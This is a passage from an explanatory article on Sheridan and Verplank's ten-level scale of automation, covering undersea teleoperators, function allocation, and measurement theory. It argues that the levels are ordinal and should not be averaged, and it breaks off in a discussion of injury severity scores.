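# Sheridan's levels of automation: how a ten-step scale divides work between people and machines, and what its numbers can and cannot measure

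## Dividing work between people and machines, and what a scale measures

Sheridan's levels of automation are a ten-step scale for describing how a person and a computer divide a decision. The steps range from the person deciding everything to the computer deciding everything. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the scale in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Later writers adapted it to aircraft, cars and, most recently, AI agents. Understanding the arguments about the scale requires some knowledge of older work on how to divide a job between people and machines, and on what a number can mean when it is assigned to something.

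### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does and which a machine does. For example, an aircraft designer must decide whether the pilot or the autopilot will hold the altitude. According to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the US nuclear regulator defines the term a little more broadly, as assigning responsibility for a function to personnel, to automation, or to a combination of them.

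Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work for the same regulator, ask two questions about automation in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*: whether the whole system must run automatically, for instance to keep it safe, and whether it can. Very few real systems meet both conditions, so most jobs need some division of labour between people and machines.

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues gave the problem of dividing work between people and machines its classic form. They were advising the US Air Navigation Development Board on research for future air traffic control, and they wanted a general way to decide which tasks to leave with controllers and pilots. They listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which the machines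 seemed to surpass people.

The human list included detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and reasoning inductively. The authors noted that the eye can pick out the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and that people recognise their own cars from any angle and under varying amounts of dust. The machine list included responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, and doing many things at once. For speed of response, the authors cited an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, far longer than an autopilot would need. Other entries had less support, and the authors admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion.

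Later writers named the result the Fitts list, or MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou write in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) that taking the list literally means automating each function that machines perform better and giving the rest to the operator. Researchers still cite the 1951 report, which is the first reference in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on dividing work between people and robots.

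The list's entries have become dated, as Fitts and his colleagues half expected. They wrote that any list of human advantages had to carry the warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) put the eleven statements to 249 engineering students and, over the internet, to 2,948 people in 103 countries. The respondents judged that machines had surpassed people at detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured opinion, not machine performance, but Sheridan came to much the same view in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2017), where he called the list obviously out of date. Fitts and his colleagues also knew of no machine capable of inductive reasoning, which they described as forming new principles from masses of data, but machine learning now does roughly that.

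Moving entries from one column to the other would update the list but leave a deeper limit in place. The list compares abilities to assign each function to either a person or a machine, so it has no room for a function that both perform together or that passes back and forth during the job. Critics whom de Winter and Dodou review added that some tasks suit both equally well and some suit neither. One of them, Rouse, asked in 1994 why a task should belong strictly to one performer. More recently, Dickerson and colleagues suggest that if more and more tasks suit either a person or a machine, allocation may have to vary with the context along a continuum.

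De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list as a broad theory of which functions engineers automate. They argue that its central claim, that work moves to machines once machines do it better, has held up well. That may be right, but the claim only predicts where work ends up. It is little help to a designer who has to specify how a pilot and an autopilot will work together during a landing.

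Oddly, Fitts and his colleagues had described intermediate arrangements a few pages before the list. They set out four possible futures for air traffic control:

- fully automatic control, with no human operators;
- automatic control, with people monitoring the equipment and taking over in emergencies;
- semi-automatic control, with people performing certain critical functions;
- control mainly by people, with better displays, computers and communication links to help them.

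The list became famous, unlike the four futures. Sheridan later wrote that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not.

### Supervising, sharing and trading

Much of Sheridan's work concerned supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a computer that reads the sensors and moves the machinery by itself for short stretches. The person watches the computer and steps in from time to time to correct or reprogram it.

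Suppose an operator on a ship wants a robot arm on the seabed to take a nut off a bolt. She guides the arm to the nut and stores a short program that makes it grip the nut, turn it half a turn and pull gently. If the nut doesn't come off, the arm lets go and the computer repeats the cycle until it does. The operator watches on a screen and can take back control at any moment by pulling her control stick. In this case, there is no good way to say whether the person or the machine removes the nut.

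Supervision also puts people in the role that Fitts and his colleagues trusted them with least. They thought people were poor monitors who grow bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep. They suggested that, in general, machines should monitor people. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to dispute this and wrote in the foreword that research could settle the matter.

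Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished two ways a person and a computer can work together. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes their definitions. The two share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times, with one handing over to the other. In sharing, the computer can extend what the person can do or relieve her of part of the load. In trading, it can stand by as a backup or replace her for a while.

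Driving a car can involve both sharing and trading control. Some steering systems share control by applying a gentle torque to keep the car in its lane while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, so the driver and the motor steer together. With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, the driver trades control by handing over the speed, keeping watch, and taking it back when necessary. If a driver uses both systems on the same trip, a single label for the whole car would not show that she is sharing the steering but trading the speed. The car can also start a handover itself, as when emergency braking overrides the driver.

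Engineers often use "shared control" for any system whose imperfect automation still needs a human. De Winter and colleagues object that many of these systems trade control between person and machine. They reserve the term for a person and a machine acting together on a task that either could, under the right conditions, also do alone. A lane-departure warning doesn't qualify because only the driver acts on it. The computer that stabilises certain military aircraft doesn't qualify either, because no pilot could do that job without it.

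### What a number on a scale can mean

Once designers recognise arrangements between manual and automatic, they can put them in order and number them. People then average the numbers, compare the gaps between them, and say that one is twice another. Whether this arithmetic means anything depends on the rule used to assign the numbers. The standard guide to that question is a four-page article by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who also sat on the executive subcommittee of the committee that submitted the 1951 report.

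Stevens (1946) wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* in response to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Its 19 members had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone, and finished as divided as they began. Stevens thought the real dispute was over the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and observed that different rules produce different kinds of scale. He distinguished four kinds by how freely one could replace every number on a scale without losing what the old numbers recorded.

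| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers record | Relabelling allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Which one is which | Any one-to-one replacement |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, hotel stars | Which ranks higher | Any replacement that preserves the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | How far apart things are | y = ax + b, with a positive |
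| Ratio | Length, number of eggs | How many times greater one thing is | y = ax, with a positive |

A football club could change all its players' shirt numbers, and the new numbers would identify the players as well as the old ones did, as long as no two players had the same number. It makes no sense to add shirt numbers or to rank players by them.

Hotel stars record more than that, since a four-star hotel is supposed to be better than a three-star one. But they record only the order, so the labels 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 would serve as well as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Changing the labels can change which group of hotels has the higher average. Suppose one chain owns two one-star hotels and a five-star hotel, while a rival owns three two-star hotels. The first chain has the higher average, 2.33 against 2. Under the new labels the averages become 3 and 4, so the rival's is higher, although the hotels are the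 same. Medians avoid this problem, because the first chain's middle hotel ranks below the rival's under any labels that keep the order.

With temperature in Celsius, the gaps between values are meaningful too. Thermometer makers establish that two intervals are equal by marking off equal volumes of expansion. The size of a degree and the position of zero are conventions, and Fahrenheit uses different ones. A Celsius reading x converts to a Fahrenheit reading y with the formula y = 1.8x + 32. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because 68 is not twice 50. Calendar dates work the same way, because each calendar counts from a chosen year.

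Length has a natural zero. Converting feet to inches multiplies every value by 12, so a plank that was twice as long as another stays twice as long. Adding a constant would change that ratio, so the values can only be relabelled by multiplication. Durations, unlike dates, also have a natural zero, as does temperature measured from absolute zero. On that temperature scale, 20 degrees Celsius is only about 3.5 per cent higher than 10.

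A statement about values on a scale is meaningful only if no allowed relabelling changes whether it is true. Stevens framed this test for statistics such as the mean and the median, and later measurement theorists extended it to statements of any kind. A statement can fail the test and still be clear English. For example, "The first chain has the higher average" is easy to understand, but whether it is true depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

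Stevens also showed how to use the test in reverse to identify a scale's type. If the scale is just as useful after adding a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it is just as useful after squaring or cubing the values, it is not an interval scale either. If any two values can be swapped without making it less useful, it is not ordinal, so it is nominal.

A measure is cardinal if it lies on an interval or a ratio scale, so that the size of a difference is meaningful as well as its direction. Economists use the word this way when they contrast cardinal with ordinal utility, though Stevens used "cardinal number" more narrowly, for counting. The numerals can't distinguish a cardinal scale from an ordinal one, because both can use the numbers 1 to 10. A cardinal scale requires an operation, like the thermometer maker's, for establishing that two gaps are equal.

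Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply these rules. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores and often get fruitful results, but he wrote that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale differ in size. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson objected to statistical software built around the four types. They argued that using the types this way left old criticisms unanswered and ignored decades of progress in data analysis. They mainly dispute whether a scale's type should dictate an analyst's choice of method. Their objection does not support the claim that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10, and anyone who averages ranks still needs some reason to think the steps are close to equal.

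## Sheridan's ten levels and how they allocate a decision

The scale began as three pages in a 188-page engineering report, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The report reviewed the sensors, control stations, programming languages and human skills involved in operating underwater machines remotely. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm, with its own sensors and motors, that extends a person's reach into a place too remote or dangerous to enter. The levels described how much of a teleoperator's work a designer could give to a computer.

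### Why neither a person nor a computer could do the job alone

Divers were the obvious alternative to teleoperators. They worked about four times faster than the machines of the day, according to *Superman*, Thurston Brooks and Sheridan's report on a computer-controlled arm that Brooks developed at MIT as Sheridan's student. But divers need elaborate equipment to work safely below about 100 metres, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate. Brooks and Sheridan estimated that, for underwater welding, an unmanned vehicle was the cheapest option per hour on the bottom at every depth beyond about 40 metres. They pointed out that productivity also affects the comparison. A vehicle that takes four times as long as a diver saves money only if it costs less than a quarter as much per hour.

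An unmanned vehicle had already recovered a hydrogen bomb that the United States lost in the sea off Palomares, Spain, in 1966. The bomb lay on a steep slope with its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while marking the spot and stayed at a distance afterwards. CURV I, a remotely operated vehicle, then made the attachments and raised the bomb. Within ten years, more than 50 remote vehicles were in use.

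Such a vehicle was hard to control entirely by hand. The operator saw the work through a camera, often in cloudy water, and moved an arm that was slower and clumsier than her own. A cable could carry signals almost instantly, but at great depth its weight and drag hampered the vehicle. Without a cable, the signals usually travel as sound, which covers about 1,500 metres per second in seawater. If the vehicle is 3,000 metres away, a picture takes two seconds to reach the operator and her command takes two more to reach the arm, so any correction comes at least four seconds after the mistake.

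Sound also carries little data, so the pictures arrived slowly, as still frames. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank considered manual control practically impossible under some of these conditions. He proposed laying a "predictor" display over the slow video or sonar picture, and operators in his simulations controlled the vehicle well with it.

Full automation was no more realistic, because a fixed program could repeat the same task but many jobs on the seabed differ each time. Handling them without a person would have taken an intelligent robot. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes Sheridan and Verplank's admission that engineers lacked both the devices and "the understanding to build such devices". Failures at depth were also expensive, which made designers cautious. Sheridan and Verplank therefore favoured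 adding modest computer help to a teleoperator while a person kept planning and higher-level decisions.

Sheridan had been working on this idea for over a decade. In 1967 he and William Ferrell had proposed a similar arrangement for machines in deep space, where signals take even longer. Sheridan later drew it as two control loops in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). A control loop measures the state of the world, compares it with a goal, acts and measures again. A computer near the arm runs a fast loop, for example by adjusting the motors to keep a steady grip. The supervising person runs a slower loop around it. The delay and the limited flow of data occur between the two loops, so they don't slow the fast one.

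Brooks tested the arrangement in the laboratory on six jobs: fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, taking a sample, operating a valve and digging. The conditions favoured manual control because there was no signal delay and the operator had a clear view. Supervisory control still improved performance over every manual method except one, in which the arm copied the movements of a second arm that the operator held, and pushed back on her hand when it met resistance. Signal delay was therefore not the only reason to share work with a computer. But the experiment compared methods of control, not the ten levels, so it couldn't show which level was best.

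### The ten levels

Most people know the levels from a shortened list that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The table below follows that version and shows, for each level, who produces the options, who chooses between them, who carries out the choice, and what the computer tells the person.

| Level | Who produces the options | Who chooses | Who acts | What the computer tells the person |
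|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person | Nothing, since it gives no help |
| 2 | Computer, which offers all of them | Person | Person | The full set of options |
| 3 | Computer, which narrows them to a few | Person | Person | The short list |
| 4 | Computer, which offers one | Person, who can reject it | Person | Its suggestion |
| 5 | Computer | Computer, but only with the person's approval | Computer | Its proposal, before acting |
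| 6 | Computer | Computer, unless the person vetoes the choice in time | Computer | Its plan, before acting |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, every time |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if the person asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nothing, since it ignores the person |

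The original list has one line per level and no columns, so a reader has to infer some of these entries. The lines for levels 2 to 4, for instance, don't include who carries out the choice. The person presumably does, because level 5 is the first level at which the computer executes anything.

### One decision at every level

The nut-removal task from the previous section, in which an arm repeatedly gives a nut half a turn and pulls, illustrates the levels. In Brooks's system, the operator set a force limit of 100 on the system's own scale. If a pull met more resistance than that, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated the cycle, but if it met less, the nut was free and the program ended.

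Suppose the arm pulls and the sensor reads 140. A person or a machine must decide what to do next. The arm could give the nut another half turn, pull harder, turn the nut the other way in case the thread has jammed, or leave it where it is.

At level 1 the operator thinks of these possibilities herself, picks one and moves the arm with her control stick. At level 2 the computer puts all four on her screen. At level 3 it might drop the harder pull and the reverse turn and show her the other two. At level 4 it shows only "another half turn". She can ignore the suggestion, and if she accepts it, she still has to move the arm.

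At level 5 the computer proposes another half turn, and the arm stays still until the operator presses a button to approve. At level 6 the computer announces the half turn and carries it out after, say, ten seconds unless she presses a button to stop it. She might see almost the same message in both cases, but if silt hides the picture and she hesitates for a minute, the arm stays still at level 5 and turns the nut at level 6.

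The signal delay also shortens the time she has to veto. If signals take two seconds each way, the computer's announcement reaches her two seconds late, and her veto takes another two seconds to get back. A ten-second window therefore leaves her six seconds to look, think and press the button. A four-second window leaves her no time, so a system nominally at level 6 works like one at level 7.

From level 7 upwards, the arm turns the nut again without waiting for anyone. At level 7, the computer tells her about each half turn after making it. At level 8, it keeps a record and shows it to her if she asks. At level 9, it reports only when its own rules call for it, perhaps after the twentieth failed pull. At level 10, it tells her nothing and ignores her. The arm can do the same thing to the nut at all four levels, which is one sign that the scale's steps are not equal.

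Brooks's actual program doesn't fit any of the ten levels exactly. The operator chose the limit of 100 in advance, along with what the arm would do above and below it. While the program ran, the computer applied her rule without consulting her, as it would at level 7 or higher. But she could still stop the arm at any moment, and the descriptions of levels 7 to 10 don't mention stopping. Brooks's programming language also had a command that sent the program to one step by default and to another if the operator pressed a different button. This works much like the veto at level 6, except that the computer doesn't announce its choice.

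Her power to stop the arm mattered because the program could not detect some of its own failures. If the nut had rusted onto the bolt, the resistance would stay above 100 and the arm would repeat its cycle indefinitely. If the gripper slipped off, the resistance would fall below 100 and the program would end as if the nut were free. An operator watching the screen could notice either problem. Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's earlier remark that "we automate what we understand and can predict" and that we hope the human supervisor will take care of the rest.

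### Giving each decision its own level

Johnson and colleagues report that the full title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". A level therefore applies to one decision, such as whether to turn a nut again. A machine makes or shares many decisions during a job, so a designer using the scale breaks the job into decisions and chooses a level for each.

The time available rules out some levels. Suppose signals take four seconds to go to the operator and back, and she needs at least one second to react. She can't take part in any decision that the arm has to make in less than five seconds. Levels 1 to 6 all require her to choose, approve or have a real chance to object, which leaves only levels 7 to 10. Level 7 is also impractical for the fastest decisions, because a computer that corrects the force of the grip many times a second would have to report every correction,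 and the operator couldn't read that many reports.

For the nut, a designer might arrive at something like this:

| Decision | Time available | Reasonable level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to remove the nut at all | Hours | 1 |
| Where to place the gripper | Minutes | 1 to 4 |
| Whether to turn again after a failed pull | Seconds or longer, since the arm can wait | 5 to 8 |
| How to adjust the motors to hold the grip | A fraction of a second | 10 |

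Even when there is enough time for a person to take part, the designer has to decide whether that person should. Brooks and Sheridan used predictability as their guide in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it performed the well-defined ones. Finding the nut in cloudy water is unpredictable, because the vehicle may have drifted and the nut may be at any angle. Once the gripper is on the nut, the cycle of turning and pulling is much the same every time.

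The right level for a decision can also change during a dive. Brooks and Sheridan thought a vehicle with an instant, reliable link to the surface would need very little autonomy. But if the link or the picture failed, the vehicle should be able to continue the task, stop or return to the surface by itself. The decision whether to turn the nut again might be at level 5 in clear water and at level 8 when the operator can't see.

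Even this small job allows many designs. Four decisions with ten possible levels each give 10,000 combinations, though the time limits exclude many of them. A single number for the whole arm would hide most of the differences between these designs. It would be especially misleading for an arm with one decision at level 1 and another at level 10, because a number near the middle of the scale might describe none of that arm's decisions.

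A system's level also depends on how finely the designer divides the job. Brooks's system let the operator join two programs, one for taking off a nut and one for putting it in a box, and start both with a single button. The operator makes the decision when she presses the button if the whole sequence counts as one decision, but the computer makes dozens without her if each turn of the nut counts separately. Both descriptions are accurate, so stating a system's level means little without also naming the decision.

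### The table of 1978 and the list of 2000

The original table, later replaced by a simpler list, had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows running between them, according to Johnson and colleagues. Sheridan and Verplank built the levels from six functions: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. At level 1, for example, the human gets the options, selects an action and starts it.

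Johnson and colleagues reproduce the entry for level 6 and add the reporting functions from level 8, so that the example contains all six functions. In simplified form it looks like this:

| What the person does | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Requests options | Gets the options |
| Asks the computer to select an action | Selects an action |
| Approves the action | Starts the action |
| Asks for a report, if she wants one | Tells her what it did |

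The arrows connect these functions into a sequence. The person's request leads the computer to get the options, and her approval allows it to start the action. In the nut example, the operator asks what the arm could do, the computer gets the options and selects another half turn, she approves, and the arm moves. She can then ask what happened.

The 2000 list dropped the person's half of this exchange. All ten of its lines begin with the computer, and the person appears mainly as someone the computer helps, waits for, informs or ignores. In the 1978 table, only the person could request options, and only the computer could report. Johnson and colleagues infer from this that Sheridan and Verplank saw the person as a supervisor who starts the work and has a duty to monitor it. The 2000 list alone gives little reason to see the person that way.

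The wording of level 6 also changed. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the 2000 version it allows "a restricted time to veto". The four-second window that left the undersea operator no chance to respond could meet the 2000 description but would plainly fail the 1978 one.

Level 1 seems to have changed too. In the 2000 list, the human makes every decision and takes every action. But PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page in an encyclopedia for oil and gas engineers, gives a shortened version in which the human does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". That wording suits a teleoperator better, since the operator never touches the nut herself, and it also suits supervisory control. When the operator presses the button for Brooks's nut program, she has thought of the task and chosen it, and the computer performs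 it. The 2000 list has no level for this division of work, because the computer acts only at levels where it has also produced and selected the option.

The shortening also removed two cautions: the original title, which referred to a single step, and a footnote that pointed to further variations on the levels. Sheridan and Verplank evidently regarded the ten levels as a selection from a larger set of possible arrangements, but a list numbered from 1 to 10 looks complete.

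Sheridan co-wrote the 2000 list, so these losses can't be blamed only on careless readers. The shorter form is also useful because it fits on a slide and can describe a decision in an aircraft or a hospital as easily as one on the seabed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restored some detail by applying the levels separately to four stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

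Versions of the scale differ in how many levels they have, so the same level number can mean different things. In the PetroWiki version, level 8 is the top of the scale, where the computer does everything autonomously. In the 2000 list, a computer at level 8 must still report what it did if a person asks. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) lists nine levels, omitting the one where the computer decides whether to report, so its level 9 corresponds to level 10 in the 2000 list. Anyone who compares two systems by their levels needs to check that both numbers come from the same version.

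### Sheridan's later remarks on the scale

Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Sheridan's comment from 2000 that the published descriptions of the scale "have been taken more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues suggest he said this because researchers had, over the years, applied a table about single decisions to all the activity of large teams of people and machines.

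Some critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. Sheridan replied in his 2017 book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank had never intended to provide any. He repeated the point in 2018, in comments quoted in *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article about automated cars in Communications of the ACM. He said the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and he named the US government's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that don't suit their context.

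Sheridan's disclaimer fits the 1978 table, which listed a range of possible arrangements for designers but contained no rule for choosing between them. The reasoning about time and predictability that helps to choose a level for the nut comes from the study of supervisory control, not from the ten descriptions alone.

Sheridan continued to use the scale to describe systems. In his 2014 article for pilots and air traffic controllers, he discussed the old argument over whether operators should stay "in the loop", taking part in control from moment to moment. He wrote that the debate was really about which level of automation to use, rather than a yes-or-no choice. He added that tools at levels 2 to 5 were beginning to appear at controllers' workstations. At those levels, a controller might receive several possible routes for an aircraft, or one recommended route that the computer would carry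 out if she approved.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, writes that the goal of computer autonomy was central to the ten levels. He calls the list "mind-limiting" because it suggests that more automation must mean less human control, and he includes his own earlier writing among the articles and textbooks that repeated this idea. His criticism reasonably describes how people have read the list, which labels one end "low" and the other "high" and puts full autonomy at the top.

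It is less convincing as an account of what Sheridan and Verplank wanted. They recommended modest computer assistance because they thought engineers could not yet build autonomous undersea robots. They expected better computers to replace some of the operator's functions eventually. But in a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, they predicted that this would place greater demands on the operator's other functions, and that the need for better interaction between people and computers would "increase, not diminish".

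## Why the ten levels cannot be read as equal steps

The descriptions of Sheridan's levels give no reason to think that moving from 4 to 5 adds as much automation as moving from 8 to 9, even though the numbers differ by one in both cases. At level 5 the computer starts carrying out actions, whereas the change from 8 to 9 affects only what the operator is told afterwards. In Stevens's terms the levels are at most an ordinal scale, and anyone who averages or subtracts them is treating them as an interval scale.

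### What changes at each step

The table below follows the 2000 list and groups steps that change the same thing. The last column shows what happens if the operator does nothing, for instance because she is looking at another screen.

| Step | What changes | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The computer lists options she would otherwise have to think of | The arm stays still |
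| 2 to 4 | The computer cuts the list to a few options, then to one | The arm stays still |
| 4 to 5 | The computer carries out the action once she approves | The arm stays still |
| 5 to 6 | Her silence counts as consent instead of refusal | The arm moves |
| 6 to 7 | She loses her veto and hears about the action afterwards | The arm moves |
| 7 to 9 | The computer reports every time, then on request, then when it decides to | The arm moves |
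| 9 to 10 | The reports stop and the computer ignores her | The arm moves |

The move from level 4 to level 5 hardly affects the choice, since at both levels the operator accepts or refuses a single suggestion. But at level 5 the machine carries out the suggestion she accepts. This helps a lot on the seabed, where she would otherwise have to steer a slow, clumsy arm. It would help someone deciding whether to send an email almost not at all, because sending it takes one click.

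The sizes of the next two steps depend on how closely the operator is watching. Suppose the computer proposes 100 half turns during a dive and 10 of them are mistakes, perhaps because the gripper has slipped. She catches every mistake she looks at, but she is busy and misses one proposal in five.

At level 5 no mistake goes ahead, because the arm waits for her approval and she either refuses it or never gives it. However, 18 of the 90 sound turns also wait for her. At level 6 none of the sound turns waits, but two mistakes go ahead while she is busy. At level 7 all ten mistakes go ahead. The step from 5 to 6 therefore adds two mistakes, and the step from 6 to 7 adds eight. If she missed four proposals in five instead, the first step would add eight and the second two. The descriptions of the levels are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the size of either step.

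The step from 6 to 7 also combines two changes, because the operator loses her veto and the computer's message moves from before the action to after it. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル*, a Japanese introduction to levels of automation, explains that research with colleagues in 1998 had revealed an important missing level between the two, which they called level 6.5. At that level, the computer announces what it is going to do and then does it, without giving the person a chance to object. The undersea operator with a four-second veto window is in this position in practice, but the announcement can still keep her from being surprised when the arm moves.

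The label 6.5 means only that a level falls between 6 and 7, not necessarily halfway, so 6.1 or 6.9 would work equally well.

A step that changes only what the operator is told can matter more than one that changes who moves the arm. As the nut example showed, the arm can behave identically from level 7 to level 9. But if the nut has rusted onto the bolt, an operator at level 7 learns after every half turn that the resistance is still above the limit, and she may realise what is wrong, while at level 9 she might hear nothing for an hour.

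### How much choice each step removes

One could try to size the steps by measuring how much choice each one takes from the person. Information theory measures choice in bits. One bit is the amount of choice settled by a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of 64 equally likely options takes six such questions, because each answer halves the number left (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), so the choice contains 6 bits.

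At level 2, the computer shows the operator all 64 options, leaving the full 6 bits of choice. If it narrows them to four at level 3, two yes-or-no questions are enough to choose among those four, so the computer has removed 4 bits. At level 4, it suggests a single option, which removes all 6 bits if the operator accepts it. Levels 5 to 10 can't remove any more because no choice among the options remains.

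| Level | Options the person chooses between | Choice removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 4 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 6 bits |
| 5 to 10 | 1 or none | 6 bits |

The steps from level 2 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 4 have no fixed size, because both depend on the length of the shortlist. With n equally likely options and a shortlist of k, the first step removes log₂(n/k) bits and the second removes log₂ k, so they are equal only if k² = n. With 64 options, a shortlist of eight makes both steps 3 bits, while a shortlist of 32 makes them 1 bit and 5 bits. In the nut example, the computer cut four options to two and then to one, so each step was 1 bit. A shortlist of three would have made the steps about 0.4 and 1.6 bits.

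The options are rarely equally likely either. If the operator would choose another half turn 85 per cent of the time, and each of the other three options 5 per cent of the time, the choice contains only about 0.85 bits of information. A computer that suggests the half turn therefore takes over very little of her decision.

Counting bits fails as a measure of automation because it gives levels 4 and 10 the same value. It reflects the narrowing of options but not the operator's veto. Counting mistakes, as in the previous example, reflects the veto but does not distinguish among levels 2 to 4, where the operator still decides everything. Experiments on human performance point to another large step, between automation that analyses information and automation that makes decisions. Each measure puts the large steps in a different place, and the scale gives no reason to prefer one measure over the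 others.

### Why an average depends on the labels

Suppose two undersea arms each require three decisions: where to place the gripper, whether to turn the nut again, and how to adjust the motors. Arm A's designers put these decisions at levels 2, 2 and 9, while arm B's designers chose 4, 5 and 5. The mean level is 4.33 for A and 4.67 for B, so B seems slightly more automated.

Changing the label of level 9 to 20 and level 10 to 21, while leaving the other labels alone, keeps the order, so an ordinal scale allows it. A's mean then rises to 8 while B's stays at 4.67, although neither arm has changed. The claim that B has the higher average therefore fails the test for meaningful statements, and so does any claim about how much higher it is.

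| Summary | Arm A | Arm B | A after relabelling | B after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.67 | 8 | 4.67 |
| Median | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of decisions at level 6 or above | One third | None | One third | None |

The medians keep their order after relabelling, as they did for the hotels. So do the shares of decisions on which the computer can act without the operator's approval, shown in the last row. But the medians rank B higher because its typical decision is more automated, while the shares rank A higher because only A has a decision that can go ahead without approval. Both rankings are meaningful, so although relabelling can rule out a bad summary, it doesn't show which of these two to use. A safety inspector would probably care more about the shares.

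Some comparisons of means hold under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order. When the levels in each arm are listed in ascending order, an arm that is at least as high as the other in every place, and higher in at least one, will have the higher mean under any such relabelling. An arm with decisions at levels 5, 6 and 9 meets this condition when compared with A. B doesn't, because it is higher than A in the first two places but lower in the third.

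An analyst who accepts that the levels are ordinal can still do a good deal with them:

- **Ranks:** decision X is at a higher level than decision Y.
- **Medians:** half of the decisions are at level 5 or below. If there is an even number of decisions and the middle two are at levels 4 and 9, the analyst should report both, since 6.5 would assume equal steps.
- **Shares above a threshold:** 30 per cent of decisions are at level 6 or above. The threshold should mark a change that matters, such as the end of required approval.
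- **Rank correlation:** operators tend to take longer to notice faults at higher levels. The calculation uses only the order of the levels and of the times. Ties are common with just ten levels, so it needs a version that allows for them.
- **Ordinal regression:** this kind of model predicts the chance that a decision falls at or above each level, from facts such as the time available. It estimates where one level gives way to the next and doesn't assume that they are evenly spaced.

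When an experiment tests how the level of automation affects reaction time, the simplest safe method is to treat each level as a separate category. The experimenter can then compare reaction times at levels 4, 5 and 6 without assuming that the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 5 to 6.

People have averaged such scores despite these problems. For example, the AI company Anthropic has averaged autonomy scores from 1 to 10 for AI agents. Car makers' levels raise a further difficulty, because they are "assigned, rather than measured", according to the industry standard from the engineering body SAE International, as quoted in the Communications of the ACM article on automated cars. A manufacturer assigns a level to each driving feature according to what it intends the feature to do. The same car can have several features at different levels, so an average for the car would combine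 the manufacturer's intentions for those features.

### A parallel from medicine

For decades, doctors have used arithmetic on ordinal grades to describe how badly someone is hurt. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades an injury from 1 for minor to 5 for critical, with 0 for no injury and 6 for an untreatable one. Because a patient may have several injuries, Susan Baker and her colleagues proposed combining the grades into an Injury Severity Score in 1974. They took the three worst-injured regions of the body, squared the highest grade in each, and added the squares, which gives a score of up to 75.

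Dehouche (2021), in *On Some Statistical and Axiomatic Properties of the Injury Severity Score*, examined the arithmetic. The original data came from 2,128 people injured in motor vehicles and taken to eight Baltimore hospitals in 1968 and 1969. They leave little doubt that the grades are unequally spaced, at least when deaths are the yardstick:

| Worst injury | Percentage who died | Increase from the grade below |
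|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 16 | 13 points |
| 5 | 64 | 48 points |

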